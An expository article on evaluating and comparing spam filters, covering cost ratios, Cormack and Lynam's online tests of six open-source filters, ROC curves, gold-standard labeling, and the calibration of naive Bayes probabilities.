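Two people can agree that a filter blocked 2 ham messages and missed 126 spam messages, and still disagree about whether to use it. If one sets the cost ratio λ at 9 and the other at 999, more tests of the filter won't settle the disagreement. But once each has stated a ratio, anyone can calculate whether the filter is worth using at that ratio. Someone who accepts λ = 999 and still recommends this version for mail like Ling-Spam has made an arithmetic mistake.

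Whether the filter is useful also depends on how much spam a person gets, which is a matter of fact. At the Austrian institute where Alexander Seewald worked, spam made up 94% of all mail, or about 17 spam messages for each legitimate one (Seewald 2004, *Combining Bayesian and Rule Score Learning*). At that ratio, about 41,000 spam messages would arrive for every 2,412 ham messages. If the version without the lemmatizer made errors at the same rates as on Ling-Spam, it would miss about 10,700 of the spam messages and block two of the ham messages, for a total cost ratio of 3.2 at λ = 999. With the same error rates and preferences, the filter was harmful on Ling-Spam but would be useful at the institute, because there is so much more spam to remove.

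### When some messages matter more than others

A single cost ratio treats a job offer and a shop's newsletter as equally bad to lose. In his evaluation, Seewald instead used a list of costs for different kinds of legitimate mail, adapted from earlier work:

| Kind of message blocked | Cost, in missed spam messages |
|---|---|
| Sensitive personal | 1,000 |
| Business | 500 |
| Orders and other e-commerce | 100 |
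| Mailing lists and discussion forums | 50 |
| Promotional offers | 25 |

The total cost ratio is calculated as before, except that the cost of each blocked message comes from the list. If the three messages that Sahami and colleagues' filter blocked in a week of real mail all counted as mailing-list mail, their total cost would be 150. That is far less than 2,997, but still more than the benefit of catching 36 spam messages.

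The list makes the evaluation more realistic, but it requires five judgements instead of one, plus a decision about where each message belongs. Seewald sorted the wrongly blocked messages by hand after the filter had run. Chain letters and stock jokes went into the category with a cost of 50, while jokes that looked original were counted as sensitive personal mail as a precaution.

Such costs are harder to use while filtering. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, which it knows before deciding. A spam filter, however, has to estimate a message's importance from the same words it uses to classify the message as spam or not.

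If the filter can't tell important mail from unimportant mail, the threshold can be derived the same way, with the average cost in place of λ. If one ham message in ten costs 1,000 to lose and the other nine cost 50 each, the average is 145 and the threshold is 145 / 146, or 0.993. The average should include only ham that the filter might plausibly block. It could be lower than the average for all ham, because newsletters and offers look more like spam than most personal letters do.

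Another objection is that the harm from errors may not be additive. Fawcett cites Ken Schneider, the chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter because users must then search the junk folder for missing messages. On that view, the first legitimate message blocked can undo nearly all of the filter's benefit, and the second does much less additional harm. No constant λ can represent this. A more complicated formula could, but somebody would have to choose that formula too.

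Fawcett concludes that researchers may not know the true costs, which only the user can estimate. He recommends letting users state approximate costs and showing how a filter performs over a range of them. The next table shows performance over such a range for two versions of the Ling-Spam filter and for the keyword patterns in Microsoft's Outlook 2000, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested on the same mail. Within each row, the filter's errors stay fixed and only λ changes.

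| Filter | Ham blocked | Spam missed | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 100 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 100 words, threshold 0.9 | 2 | 104 | 4.54 | 3.94 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| Naive Bayes, 300 words, threshold 0.999 | 0 | 175 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Outlook 2000, case-sensitive patterns | 25 | 292 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Of the two naive Bayes filters, the 100-word version is better at cost ratios below 35.5, and the 300-word version is better above that. Someone who is sure only that losing a legitimate message is between 5 and 30 times as bad as missing a spam message can therefore choose the 100-word version without settling on an exact ratio. Both versions do better than the Outlook patterns at every cost ratio in the table, so people with very different preferences can agree on that comparison. However, the figure of 2.75 at λ = 999 depends on the filter never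 blocking ham.

Gómez Hidalgo (2002), in *Evaluating cost-sensitive unsolicited bulk email categorization*, compared five learning methods, including naive Bayes, using a technique for cases where the costs are unknown, and found that none was best across the whole range of costs.

Another approach is to set a maximum false positive rate and catch as much spam as possible within it. *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers* (Kołcz and Yih, 2007) recommends this as more practical, because it is hard to know the costs or get accurate probabilities. But somebody still has to choose the maximum, and Fawcett notes that a 2003 data-mining competition set it at 1% without giving a reason. On Ling-Spam, 1% would allow a filter to block 24 legitimate messages. A filter that blocked that many would be worth using only if the user's cost ratio were below about 20, even if it caught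 all 481 spam messages.

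## Eight months of one person's mail: six filters compared

Ling-Spam combined the ham of a mailing list with the spam of one person, and the researchers who built it ignored the order in which the messages had arrived. Gordon Cormack and Thomas Lynam of the University of Waterloo wanted a test closer to ordinary use. For *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, they collected every message that one person, whom they call X, received between August 2003 and March 2004. Of the 49,086 messages, 9,038 were ham and 40,048 were spam. X had used the same address for twenty years. He had started using a filter in 2002, after overlooking two important messages that arrived among bursts of spam.

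Cormack and Lynam ran six open-source filters on this mail. Five (Bogofilter, CRM114, DSPAM, SpamBayes and SpamProbe) rely almost entirely on what they learn from sorted messages. SpamAssassin, the sixth, also has hand-written rules, and the researchers tested its parts separately and together. The study covers eleven configurations in all, including the one X had been using.

### Testing in order of arrival

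A test program passed the messages to each filter one at a time, in the order X had received them. The filter returned a verdict and a score. The program then gave it the correct label, which the filter could learn from before the next message. Each filter began with an empty memory and, with few exceptions, its default settings.

Cross-validation would have made the filters' task easier. Cormack and Lynam give the example of five nearly identical spam messages that arrive close together. If someone divides the mail at random into ten parts, the training mail will almost certainly include several of the five, so the test doesn't show how the filter handles the first one. Random division also hides gradual change. Spam rose from about 76% of X's mail to about 87% over the eight months, which doubled the odds that a new message was spam. A class prior based on the first few weeks would have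 been out of date by the end. Cormack and Lynam's test was still more favourable to the filters than real use, because it assumed that X noticed every error and reported it at once.

The study's main results are the share of ham each filter blocked and the share of spam it missed. Unlike precision, these rates don't depend directly on how much of a person's mail is spam. SpamProbe blocked 0.34% of the ham and missed 1.03% of the spam. In X's mail its precision was 99.9%, since 31 of the 39,666 messages it blocked were ham. In a mailbox where one message in ten is spam, the same error rates would give a precision of 97.0%.

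The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The full version of SpamAssassin, trained with correct labels, blocked 6 of the 9,038 ham messages, or 0.07%, with an interval of 0.02% to 0.14%. If the true rate were 0.14%, six or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.02%, six or more would be just as unlikely.

The calculation treats X's messages as independent draws from an infinite, hypothetical population of similar mail, an idea the authors take from Fisher. They prefer to "avoid a discussion of the philosophy of statistics and defer to common practice", so they used frequentist methods to test filters that most people call Bayesian. Independence is a doubtful assumption for messages, as it is for words. The configuration X had been using blocked eight ham messages, three of them automated messages from one source on one day. When errors cluster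 like this, the interval understates the true uncertainty.

### Hand-written rules and learning in SpamAssassin

SpamAssassin adds up the weights of all the rules a message matches and classifies the message as spam if the total exceeds 5. Its learner, based on Graham's and Robinson's proposals, converts its estimate into one more weight, which can be negative. People wrote the more than 500 rules, but Seewald explains that the developers used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to fit the weights to a large collection of sorted mail. The rules are much like the features that Sahami and colleagues thought up at their meeting, except that the weights came from other people's mail and stayed fixed afterwards.

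| Configuration | Ham blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 17 (0.19%) | 3,802 (9.49%) |
| Learner only, trained with correct labels | 15 (0.17%) | 840 (2.10%) |
| Both, trained with correct labels | 6 (0.07%) | 605 (1.51%) |
| Both, trained automatically using the rules' scores | 6 (0.07%) | 2,999 (7.49%) |
| Both, trained on the filter's own verdicts | 10 (0.11%) | 3,246 (8.11%) |

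On this mail, learning caught much more spam than the rules did and was about equally good at sparing ham. Combining the two was better at both than using either alone. Most of the improvement in catching spam depended on correct labels, since the two versions that trained themselves missed about five times as much spam as the version with labels.

The differences in ham are small, so Cormack and Lynam used a paired test, which considers only the messages that one filter got right and the other got wrong. If two filters are equally good, each such message is equally likely to favour either of them. For the combination against the learner alone, they report a probability just under 0.004 that chance would produce so large a difference. That matches nine disagreements that all favoured the combination, because 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 0.0039. The six ham messages that the combination blocked must then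 all have been among the learner's fifteen, so adding the rules saved the other nine. For the combination against the rules alone, the reported probability is just under 0.035, which matches 6 and 17 errors with no message in common, so adding the learner saved all seventeen messages that the rules would have blocked.

Seewald found a larger gap in his own mail. SpamAssassin's rules alone missed 64.7% of his recent spam, compared with 9.5% when he added a learner trained on his mail for six months. He also ran both versions on legitimate mail from three colleagues. Adding the learner reduced the share of messages blocked in one mailbox, from 0.3% to 0.1%, but raised it in the other two, from 0.2% to 0.4% and from 0.8% to 1.4%. These changes involve only a few messages, but the learner trained on Seewald's mail showed no clear advantage in protecting his colleagues' legitimate mail.

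### The best learner depends on λ

Cormack and Lynam decline to combine the two error rates into a single score. *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, their report on a later and larger round of tests, compares filters to cars. Engineers want to reduce both deaths per kilometre and fuel per kilometre, but adding the two together would be meaningless. But anyone choosing a filter must still weigh the two kinds of error, and the cost ratio λ makes that judgement explicit. The next table uses λ to express each learner's errors as an equivalent number of missed spam messages. With no filter, the total would be 40,048.

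| Filter | Ham blocked | Spam missed | λ = 1 | λ = 9 | λ = 100 | λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamProbe | 31 | 413 | 444 | 692 | 3,513 | 31,382 |
| SpamAssassin's learner | 15 | 840 | 855 | 975 | 2,340 | 15,825 |
| Bogofilter | 7 | 2,656 | 2,663 | 2,719 | 3,356 | 9,649 |
| SpamBayes | 15 | 2,348 | 2,363 | 2,483 | 3,848 | 17,333 |
| DSPAM | 116 | 791 | 907 | 1,835 | 12,391 | 116,675 |
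| CRM114 | 295 | 397 | 692 | 3,052 | 29,897 | 295,102 |

(The paper's breakdown of missed spam by type prints 421 for SpamProbe, but its published rate of 1.03% corresponds to 413.)

SpamProbe and SpamAssassin's learner cost the same when:

31λ + 413 = 15λ + 840, so 16λ = 427 and λ = 26.7

SpamAssassin's learner and Bogofilter cost the same when:

15λ + 840 = 7λ + 2,656, so 8λ = 1,816 and λ = 227

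SpamProbe therefore has the lowest weighted error of the six for someone with a λ of 1 to 26, SpamAssassin's learner from 26 to 227, and Bogofilter above 227. SpamBayes never has the lowest, because SpamAssassin's learner blocked the same number of ham messages and missed far less spam. At λ = 999, SpamProbe is still better than no filter, although it blocked 31 ham messages. On Ling-Spam, two blocked messages were enough to make a filter worse than none at that ratio, but X received 83 times as much spam as Ling-Spam contains.

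The boundary at 227 is much less certain than the one at 26.7. The paired tests found a significant difference between the 31 ham messages that SpamProbe blocked and the 15 that SpamAssassin's learner blocked, but no significant difference between those 15 and Bogofilter's 7. If the long-run difference were two messages in 9,038 instead of the observed eight, Bogofilter would be the better choice only above a λ of about 900.

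Cormack and Lynam compare learners in one experiment and SpamAssassin's configurations in another. Both experiments used the same mail, though, so someone choosing a filter could also consider the full SpamAssassin, whose weighted error total is 6λ + 605. That is lower than the total for SpamAssassin's learner or Bogofilter at any λ, and lower than SpamProbe's when λ is above about 7.7 (25λ > 192). People who set λ at 10 and at 999 would disagree about the best pure learner, but on these figures both would choose the full SpamAssassin.

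### ROC curves

The results in the table also depend on the default threshold chosen by each filter's developers. Bogofilter might block less ham than SpamProbe because it is better at telling ham from spam, or only because it requires a higher score before blocking a message. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve helps distinguish between these explanations. It uses the filter's recorded scores to plot the share of spam caught against the share of ham blocked at every possible threshold.

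Suppose two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.6, and two ham messages score 0.7 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.8 catches half the spam and blocks no ham. Lowering it to 0.65 blocks half the ham without catching more spam, and a threshold of 0.5 catches all the spam while still blocking half the ham. The area under the resulting curve is 0.75. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen ham message, since the spam message scores higher in three of the four pairs. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

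Changing a naive Bayes filter's class prior has the same effect as moving its threshold, so the order of the scores and the curve stay the same. A mistaken class prior or an unsuitable cost ratio only puts the filter at the wrong point on its curve, and its owner can correct this by moving the threshold. Moving the threshold can't correct the effects of poorly chosen features or a bad word-level prior, because these can change the order of the scores.

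In X's mail, the full SpamAssassin put 0.06% of the pairs in the wrong order. The figures for the pure learners were 0.08% for Bogofilter, 0.09% for SpamProbe, 0.15% for SpamAssassin's learner and 0.16% for SpamBayes. The differences between these four learners were not statistically significant, and Cormack and Lynam attribute most of the variation in their error rates to the choice of threshold. DSPAM and CRM114 were clearly worse, at 1.03% and 1.10%.

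The area includes thresholds that nobody would use, so two filters with the same area can differ at the thresholds people would use. In the 2005 tests, which included X's mail, one filter based on CRM114 and another from the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia had almost identical areas. With each threshold set to block 0.1% of the ham, the first missed 9.65% of the spam and the second 3.56%. Under the same condition, newer versions of Bogofilter, SpamAssassin's learner and SpamProbe missed 3.90%, 6.19% and 15.54%. So Bogofilter seems to suit a cautious user better, even after allowing for its threshold. However, 0.1% of X's ham is only nine messages, so a few unusual ones could change these figures considerably.

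### How X's labels became the gold standard

A gold standard is the set of labels that a test treats as correct. X's first labels came from the SpamAssassin copy that sorted his mail as it arrived, and from his corrections at the time. Cormack and Lynam ran filters on the mail and compared the results with these labels. X then rechecked every message where a filter and a label disagreed, and changed the label if he now thought it was wrong. They repeated this with more filters until a round produced no changes.

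X changed 421 messages from ham to spam and 8 from spam to ham. Without these corrections, a filter that caught all 421 spam messages would have appeared to block 421 ham messages, when the best filters blocked only six or seven. Around three-fifths of the 421 were "backscatter", automatic rejection notices for spam sent with X's address forged as the sender. At one point so many arrived that X skipped many of them without recording a verdict.

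Re-judging only the disagreements saves a lot of work, but it can't reveal a wrong label that every filter agrees with. Any such label makes all the filters look better than they are. X may also have been influenced by knowing that a message was in dispute. Cormack and Lynam report finding no further errors in X's labels when they inspected the results of the 2005 tests, which added dozens of filters.

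Repeated checking matters because careful people make about as many mistakes as good filters. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, cites an experiment in which Bill Yerazunis, the creator of CRM114, sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three, or 0.16%. Seewald found four spam messages in collections of ham that he had already checked, and had to repeat all his experiments. He estimated his error rate at 0.12%. The full SpamAssassin blocked 0.07% of X's ham, so a single careful sorting might not have been accurate enough to measure that rate.

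Strangers disagree far more about which messages are spam. In 2006, the programmer John Graham-Cumming invited the public to vote on messages from another collection, which Cormack and Lynam had built from the e-mail of the energy company Enron and given a gold standard. According to the counts in *SpamOrHam* (Graham-Cumming 2006), the voters agreed with the official label on 92% of the messages after some 207,000 votes. Several voters classified electronic greeting cards and a genuine US Airways advertisement as spam, and many accepted a fraudulent message purportedly from PayPal. Voters also found mistakes in the gold standard, including a message to an alumni mailing list that had been labelled as spam.

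Some of these disagreements are about facts the voters didn't have. Cormack and Lynam define spam as unsolicited, unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship with the recipient. Whether the airline's advertisement meets this definition depends on whether the recipient was a customer and wanted it. X knew this about his own mail, but the people who labelled the Enron mail had to infer it, and they later reclassified many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings from spam to ham.

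Other cases depend on a decision about what the word "spam" should cover. Cormack and Lynam counted backscatter as spam because it results from spam, although it comes from legitimate mail servers. By their rough estimate, it made up about 1% of the spam, or some 400 messages, and the full SpamAssassin missed around half of it. If they had counted backscatter as ham, the same verdicts would have included roughly 200 blocked ham messages instead of six. (The filter would also have learned from different labels, so its verdicts would not have been quite the same.)

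Cormack argues against responding to this problem by treating the choice of filter as merely a matter of taste, or by looking for a definition of spam that removes the subjective part. X's labels were personal judgements, but anyone who accepts them and runs the same filters will get the same error rates. CRM114 blocked 295 ham messages and Bogofilter blocked 7, so Bogofilter would still have blocked fewer if many individual labels were changed. Changing two labels could reverse the order of filters that blocked 6 and 7.

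### Which messages the filters blocked

After the tests, the researchers sorted the blocked ham into seven types and estimated from a random sample how common each type was in X's mail. The table leaves out advertising and first messages from strangers, which together made up about 1% of the ham.

| | Personal | Delivery notices | News | Mailing lists | Transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ham | 51% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 4% |
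| Blocked by the rules alone | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked by SpamAssassin's learner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Blocked by the full SpamAssassin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Blocked by Bogofilter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Blocked by SpamProbe | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

The rules and the learner had almost the same overall rate of blocked ham, but more than half of the rules' errors were personal letters, compared with one of the learner's fifteen. For someone who cares most about personal mail, this is a large difference that a single λ does not capture. The full SpamAssassin and Bogofilter blocked none of roughly 4,600 personal messages. By the rule of three, the true rate for such messages is probably below one in 1,500.

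Cormack and Lynam suggest that the messages most at risk may be the less critical ones. They made this judgement after seeing the errors, as Sahami and colleagues did with their three blocked messages, but Cormack and Lynam left the errors in the totals. The evidence is mixed. Three of the full SpamAssassin's six errors were transactions, a type that includes receipts, passwords and travel itineraries. Cormack later argued that people are certain to notice when an electronic ticket fails to arrive and will look for it, but would have no reason to look for an unexpected message from a spouse asking them to come home at once.

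The timing of the errors also reduces the likely harm. The best filters blocked only a handful of ham messages early in the test and none in the second half. The researchers suppose a filter often makes such mistakes soon after someone subscribes to a service, when the person is most likely to notice a missing message.

### The rules became less effective

Cormack and Lynam fitted a curve to the errors of SpamAssassin's rules and estimated that the rules missed 7.73% of spam at the start of the eight months and 11.37% at the end. The rules and their weights did not change, so the spam must have become harder for them to detect, whether or not spammers intended this.

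None of the learners got worse over the same period. By the same method, Bogofilter's miss rate fell from 7.95% to 5.50% and the rate for SpamAssassin's learner fell from 2.51% to 1.74%, while SpamBayes stayed at just under 6%. These figures combine the effect of harder spam with the benefit of more training, and the study can't separate the two. The learners also had a correct label for every message, which few users would provide.

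The rules may have lost effectiveness faster than the study measured. The researchers used the versions that were current in February 2004, near the end of the period, so the rules' writers could already have seen much of the earlier spam. Someone who installed a set of rules in August 2003 and never updated it might have had worse results.

### Other mailboxes and other versions of naive Bayes

One person's mail can't show which filter would suit other people. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, Metsis and colleagues (2006) compared five versions of the method on six collections, each combining one Enron employee's ham with spam from elsewhere. They kept each class's messages in order of arrival and varied the proportion of spam over time. All five versions make the independence assumption, but they use words differently. One records only whether each word is present, as Sahami and colleagues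 did, and another counts every occurrence. A third is like the second but counts each word at most once per message. The remaining two model how often words occur. One uses a single bell curve for each word and class, and the other, flexible Bayes, uses a more adaptable curve.

*User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models* (Singh, 2019), which set out to replicate this work, summarises the results. No version of naive Bayes was best on all six collections. The version that counts each word at most once did well on four, and flexible Bayes was better in other cases. The largest vocabulary, 3,000 words, gave the best results, but adding words did not always help. Anyone who uses naive Bayes therefore still has to choose a version, and the evidence may favour different versions for different mailboxes.

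The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of shared tests for search and filtering programs, extended Cormack and Lynam's method to many more filters. Cormack (2006) reports in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* that the 2005 spam track tested 53 filters on four collections totaling 318,482 messages. Three of the collections, including X's, were private, and their owners ran other people's filters on them so that nobody had to publish personal letters. The fourth, the Enron collection, was public, so anyone could use it to repeat the tests. To build it, Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 recent spam messages to the company's mail and altered the dates, names and addresses to match. They expected these changes to distort the results, but the results differed no more between the public and private collections than among the private ones.

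The same filter's error rates could still differ greatly between users. At its default settings, Bogofilter missed 6.51% of X's spam but 73.03% of the spam of another user, S. B., whose 7,006 messages included only 775 spam. The threshold was part of the reason, because Bogofilter blocked none of S. B.'s ham and the threshold could have been lower. But even with the threshold set to block 0.1% of the ham in each mailbox, Bogofilter missed 3.90% of X's spam and 30.97% of S. B.'s. X's error rate would have been a very poor forecast of S. B.'s, although both were measured correctly.

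The 2007 track relaxed the assumption that users report every error. According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, that year's collection contained all 75,419 messages delivered to one mail server over three months. In one test, the filters received correct labels for only the first 10,000 messages and then had to classify the rest. Lynam (2009) argues in his doctoral thesis that such tests led to substantially better filters. He reports that the best method known at the time was to combine the results of several filters.

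## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

A ROC curve depends only on the order of a filter's scores. Doubling every message's log-odds would raise a probability of 90% to almost 99% but leave the curve unchanged. A filter can therefore do well in tests like Cormack and Lynam's and still produce probabilities that are badly wrong.

Anyone with labelled mail can check whether a filter puts messages in the right folder, whether it scores spam higher than ham, and whether its probabilities match how often messages are spam. This last property is called calibration. If a filter is well calibrated, 80% of the messages it scores at 0.8 are spam. Naive Bayes often classifies and ranks messages well but is poorly calibrated, mainly because of the independence assumption.

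### Ten words counted ten times

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the same ten-word footer appears in 30% of spam and 10% of ham. The ten words never occur separately. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, but once you have seen one of them, the other nine add no information. The correct odds are 3 to 1, so 75% of messages with the footer are spam. Naive Bayes multiplies all ten ratios and gets odds of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, which is a probability of 99.998%.

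Someone who minds both kinds of error equally should send these messages to the junk folder whichever figure is right. If the footer is the only evidence, the ranking is right too, because messages with it are more likely to be spam than messages without it. But a filter with a threshold of 0.999 will block every message with the footer, and a quarter of them are ham. By the threshold rule, 0.999 suits a person who considers blocking a ham message 999 times as bad as missing a spam message. For that person, blocking one of these messages is on average as bad as missing about 250 spam messages, while delivering it is on average as bad as missing 0.75.

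Counting the same evidence more than once can also make naive Bayes rank messages in the wrong order. A message whose only evidence is one word with a ratio of 20 has a 95% chance of being spam. Naive Bayes ranks it below a message with the footer, even though that message has only a 75% chance of being spam.

### Scoring a stated probability

Two common measures test the probabilities themselves, and lower scores are better on both. Let p be the stated probability of spam, and let y be 1 if the message is spam and 0 if it is ham. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over the test messages. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is the average over the same messages of −ln p for spam and −ln(1 − p) for ham.

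If a share q of similar messages are spam, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. The expected logarithmic score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so this score is also lowest there. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, nobody can expect a better score by stating a probability they don't believe.

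Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, honestly reporting 0.75 for messages with the footer would give an expected penalty of 0.375, while claiming certainty would lower it to 0.25.

The table gives the expected scores for messages with the footer.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
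| 0.75 (correct) | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 0.99998 (naive Bayes) | 0.25 | 2.75 |

Naive Bayes does no better here on the Brier score than giving every message a probability of 50%, and it does four times worse on the logarithmic score. Both rules are proper, so choosing between them takes judgement. The logarithmic score suits someone with a very high threshold, for whom the difference between 0.99 and 0.99998 matters. But a single message can make the total penalty infinite if the filter gives its true class a probability of zero. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting rules from classifiers, avoids this by raising any probability below 10⁻¹⁵ to that value, which limits the penalty for each prediction to 34.5.

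A well-calibrated filter can still be useless for sorting mail. If half of all mail is spam, a filter that gives every message a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate spam from legitimate mail. The Brier score would reveal this flaw because it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell high-risk cases from low-risk ones, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains.

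### Correct decisions from wrong probabilities

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, asked why naive Bayes works even when its assumption is false. They compared it with three more sophisticated learning programs on 28 public data sets, none of them e-mail. They split each set at random 20 times, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest. Naive Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1%, compared with 76.2% to 77.6% for the others. It beat the decision-tree program C4.5 on 19 of the 28 sets.

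Domingos and Pazzani tested whether naive Bayes did well because the features in these data sets happened to be nearly independent. They measured how strongly pairs of features depended on each other within each class, and found substantial dependence in many of the sets where naive Bayes did best. The average dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes compared with any of the other programs.

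They explain that naive Bayes can choose the right class even when its probability is badly wrong, as when it assigns 0.99 to a class whose true probability is 0.51.

They also work through a case with two equally common classes and three features, A, B and C, in which B is an exact copy of A and C is independent of both. Let p be the probability of the first class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The best rule chooses the first class when:

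q > 1 − p

Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it chooses the first class when:

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.35, the two rules disagree, because the first requires q to exceed 0.4 and the second only 0.31. If all combinations of p and q are equally likely, the rules disagree in only about 10% of cases, even though the independence assumption is about as wrong as it can be for A and B.

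This result is less reassuring for spam filters, because it assumes both kinds of error are equally bad. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should block a message only if its probability of being spam exceeds 0.9. The message with a true probability of 0.51 should go to the inbox, but naive Bayes would block it. A high threshold makes decisions depend on extreme probabilities, which repeated counting distorts most.

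The problem is worse for text because messages contain so many words. *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates* (Bennett, 2000) presents evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. Some of this is justified because a longer text can contain more evidence, but additional words often repeat information from earlier ones. Suppose every word in a message has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is weak evidence. Twenty such words give odds of 6.7 to 1, and two hundred give about 190 million to 1. Bennett tried a family of formulas that slow this growth and fitted their parameters to data.

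Kołcz and Yih, who worked on spam, propose averaging the words' log-odds instead of adding them. Robinson's first method for SpamBayes did roughly the same. The average can never be more extreme than the strongest single word, so a message of ambiguous words can't get a confident score. For the footer, averaging gives the correct probability, 0.75. But it also gives 0.75 for ten independent words with the same individual scores, where the correct probability is 0.99998.

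### Repairing the scores

Another option is to leave naive Bayes unchanged and correct its probabilities afterwards. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, tested a simple method. They sorted the training examples by score and divided them into ten equal-sized bins. A new example's probability of being in a class is then the fraction of training examples in its bin that belong to that class. If 75% of the training messages in the top bin were spam, a new message scoring 0.99998 would get a spam probability of 0.75.

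They tried this on records from a charity, which had to decide which past donors to write to again. Each letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times the amount expected if the person donated was more than that. If that amount was $15, the threshold was about 4.5%. The researchers trained their methods on 95,412 people and tested them on another 96,367, of whom about 5% donated. All the methods used the same estimates of how much each person would give.

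| Probability of a donation | Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, uncorrected | 0.0506 | $9,531 |
| Naive Bayes with bins | 0.0476 | $14,642 |
| The overall share of donors, for everyone | 0.0480 | $12,252 |
| 100% for everyone | 0.949 | $10,560 |

(The paper adds up the squared errors for both classes, which doubles them. The table uses the single-class version.)

Uncorrected naive Bayes ranked people very well by how likely they were to donate, but the charity would have earned more by writing to everyone than by using the uncorrected scores to choose recipients. Binning raised the profit by 54%. The improvement came entirely from better probabilities, because binning preserves the order of people in different bins and loses the order within each bin, so it adds no information about who is more likely to donate. On a second data set, binning reduced the Brier score from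 0.067 to 0.054, the best result of any method tested.

Zadrozny and Elkan note that most learning methods need separate data for the correction, because a method's scores look too good on the examples it learned from. They considered this unnecessary for naive Bayes and used the same data to train the classifier and correct its scores. The test data were separate, so the improvement doesn't come from testing on the training examples.

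Bins are crude, since ten bins allow only ten different probabilities. In a spam filter, a top bin containing a tenth of all mail could not separate messages that are 99% likely to be spam from those that are 99.99% likely. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005) confirmed that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and tried two smoother corrections. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, point out that isotonic regression easily overfits small data sets, while the logistic curve can make naive Bayes probabilities worse because it suits scores with a bell-shaped distribution in each class. Naive Bayes scores are heavily skewed. Their alternative, beta calibration, has three adjustable numbers:

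corrected log-odds = a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c

If b = −a, the formula multiplies the stated log-odds by a and then adds c. For the footer, a = 0.1 and c = 0 turn 0.99998 into 0.75. Multiplying by an a below 1 counteracts repeated counting, and adding c corrects the class prior.

All these corrections depend on new mail resembling the mail used to make them. If someone corrects a filter on mail that is half spam and then uses it in a mailbox that is 20% spam, messages with the footer will still get a score of 0.75, but only 43% of them will be spam.

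### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regard naive Bayes as a standard example of poor calibration. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) includes it in its experiments partly for that reason. Correcting its scores is now routine, and scikit-learn's documentation demonstrates the logistic and isotonic methods on naive Bayes. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, a 2026 medical paper, applies beta calibration to naive Bayes. It fits the correction on the training part of each cross-validation round and applies it to the held-out part.

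Other work tries to make the probabilities more accurate in the first place. In *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Naive Bayes*, Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026) replace the usual fixed prior for rare feature values with one whose strength is chosen to make the counts in the training data most probable. They also tried weighting each feature by the square root of its mutual information with the class, so that weak features count for less.

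The results were measured by expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bands by their stated confidence. It takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, then averages the gaps, weighting each band by the number of predictions in it. The table shows this error for three data sets, none of them e-mail.

| Data set | Fixed prior | Learned prior | Learned prior and weights |
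|---|---|---|---|
| amazon-employee | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| click-prediction | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.032 |
| nomao | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.071 |

On nomao, the learned prior made no difference and all the improvement came from the weights. On click-prediction, it improved the probabilities but reduced accuracy from 80.8% to 79.2%. Learning the prior doesn't remove judgement entirely, because the researchers still chose limits for its strength, and the program returns to the fixed prior for any class with fewer than ten examples.

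According to *V-ECE* (2026), the banded estimate of calibration error tends to be too high and depends on how many bands someone chooses. How much calibration matters is also a judgement. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) combines calibration error with two other measures in a single index and gives it half the weight.

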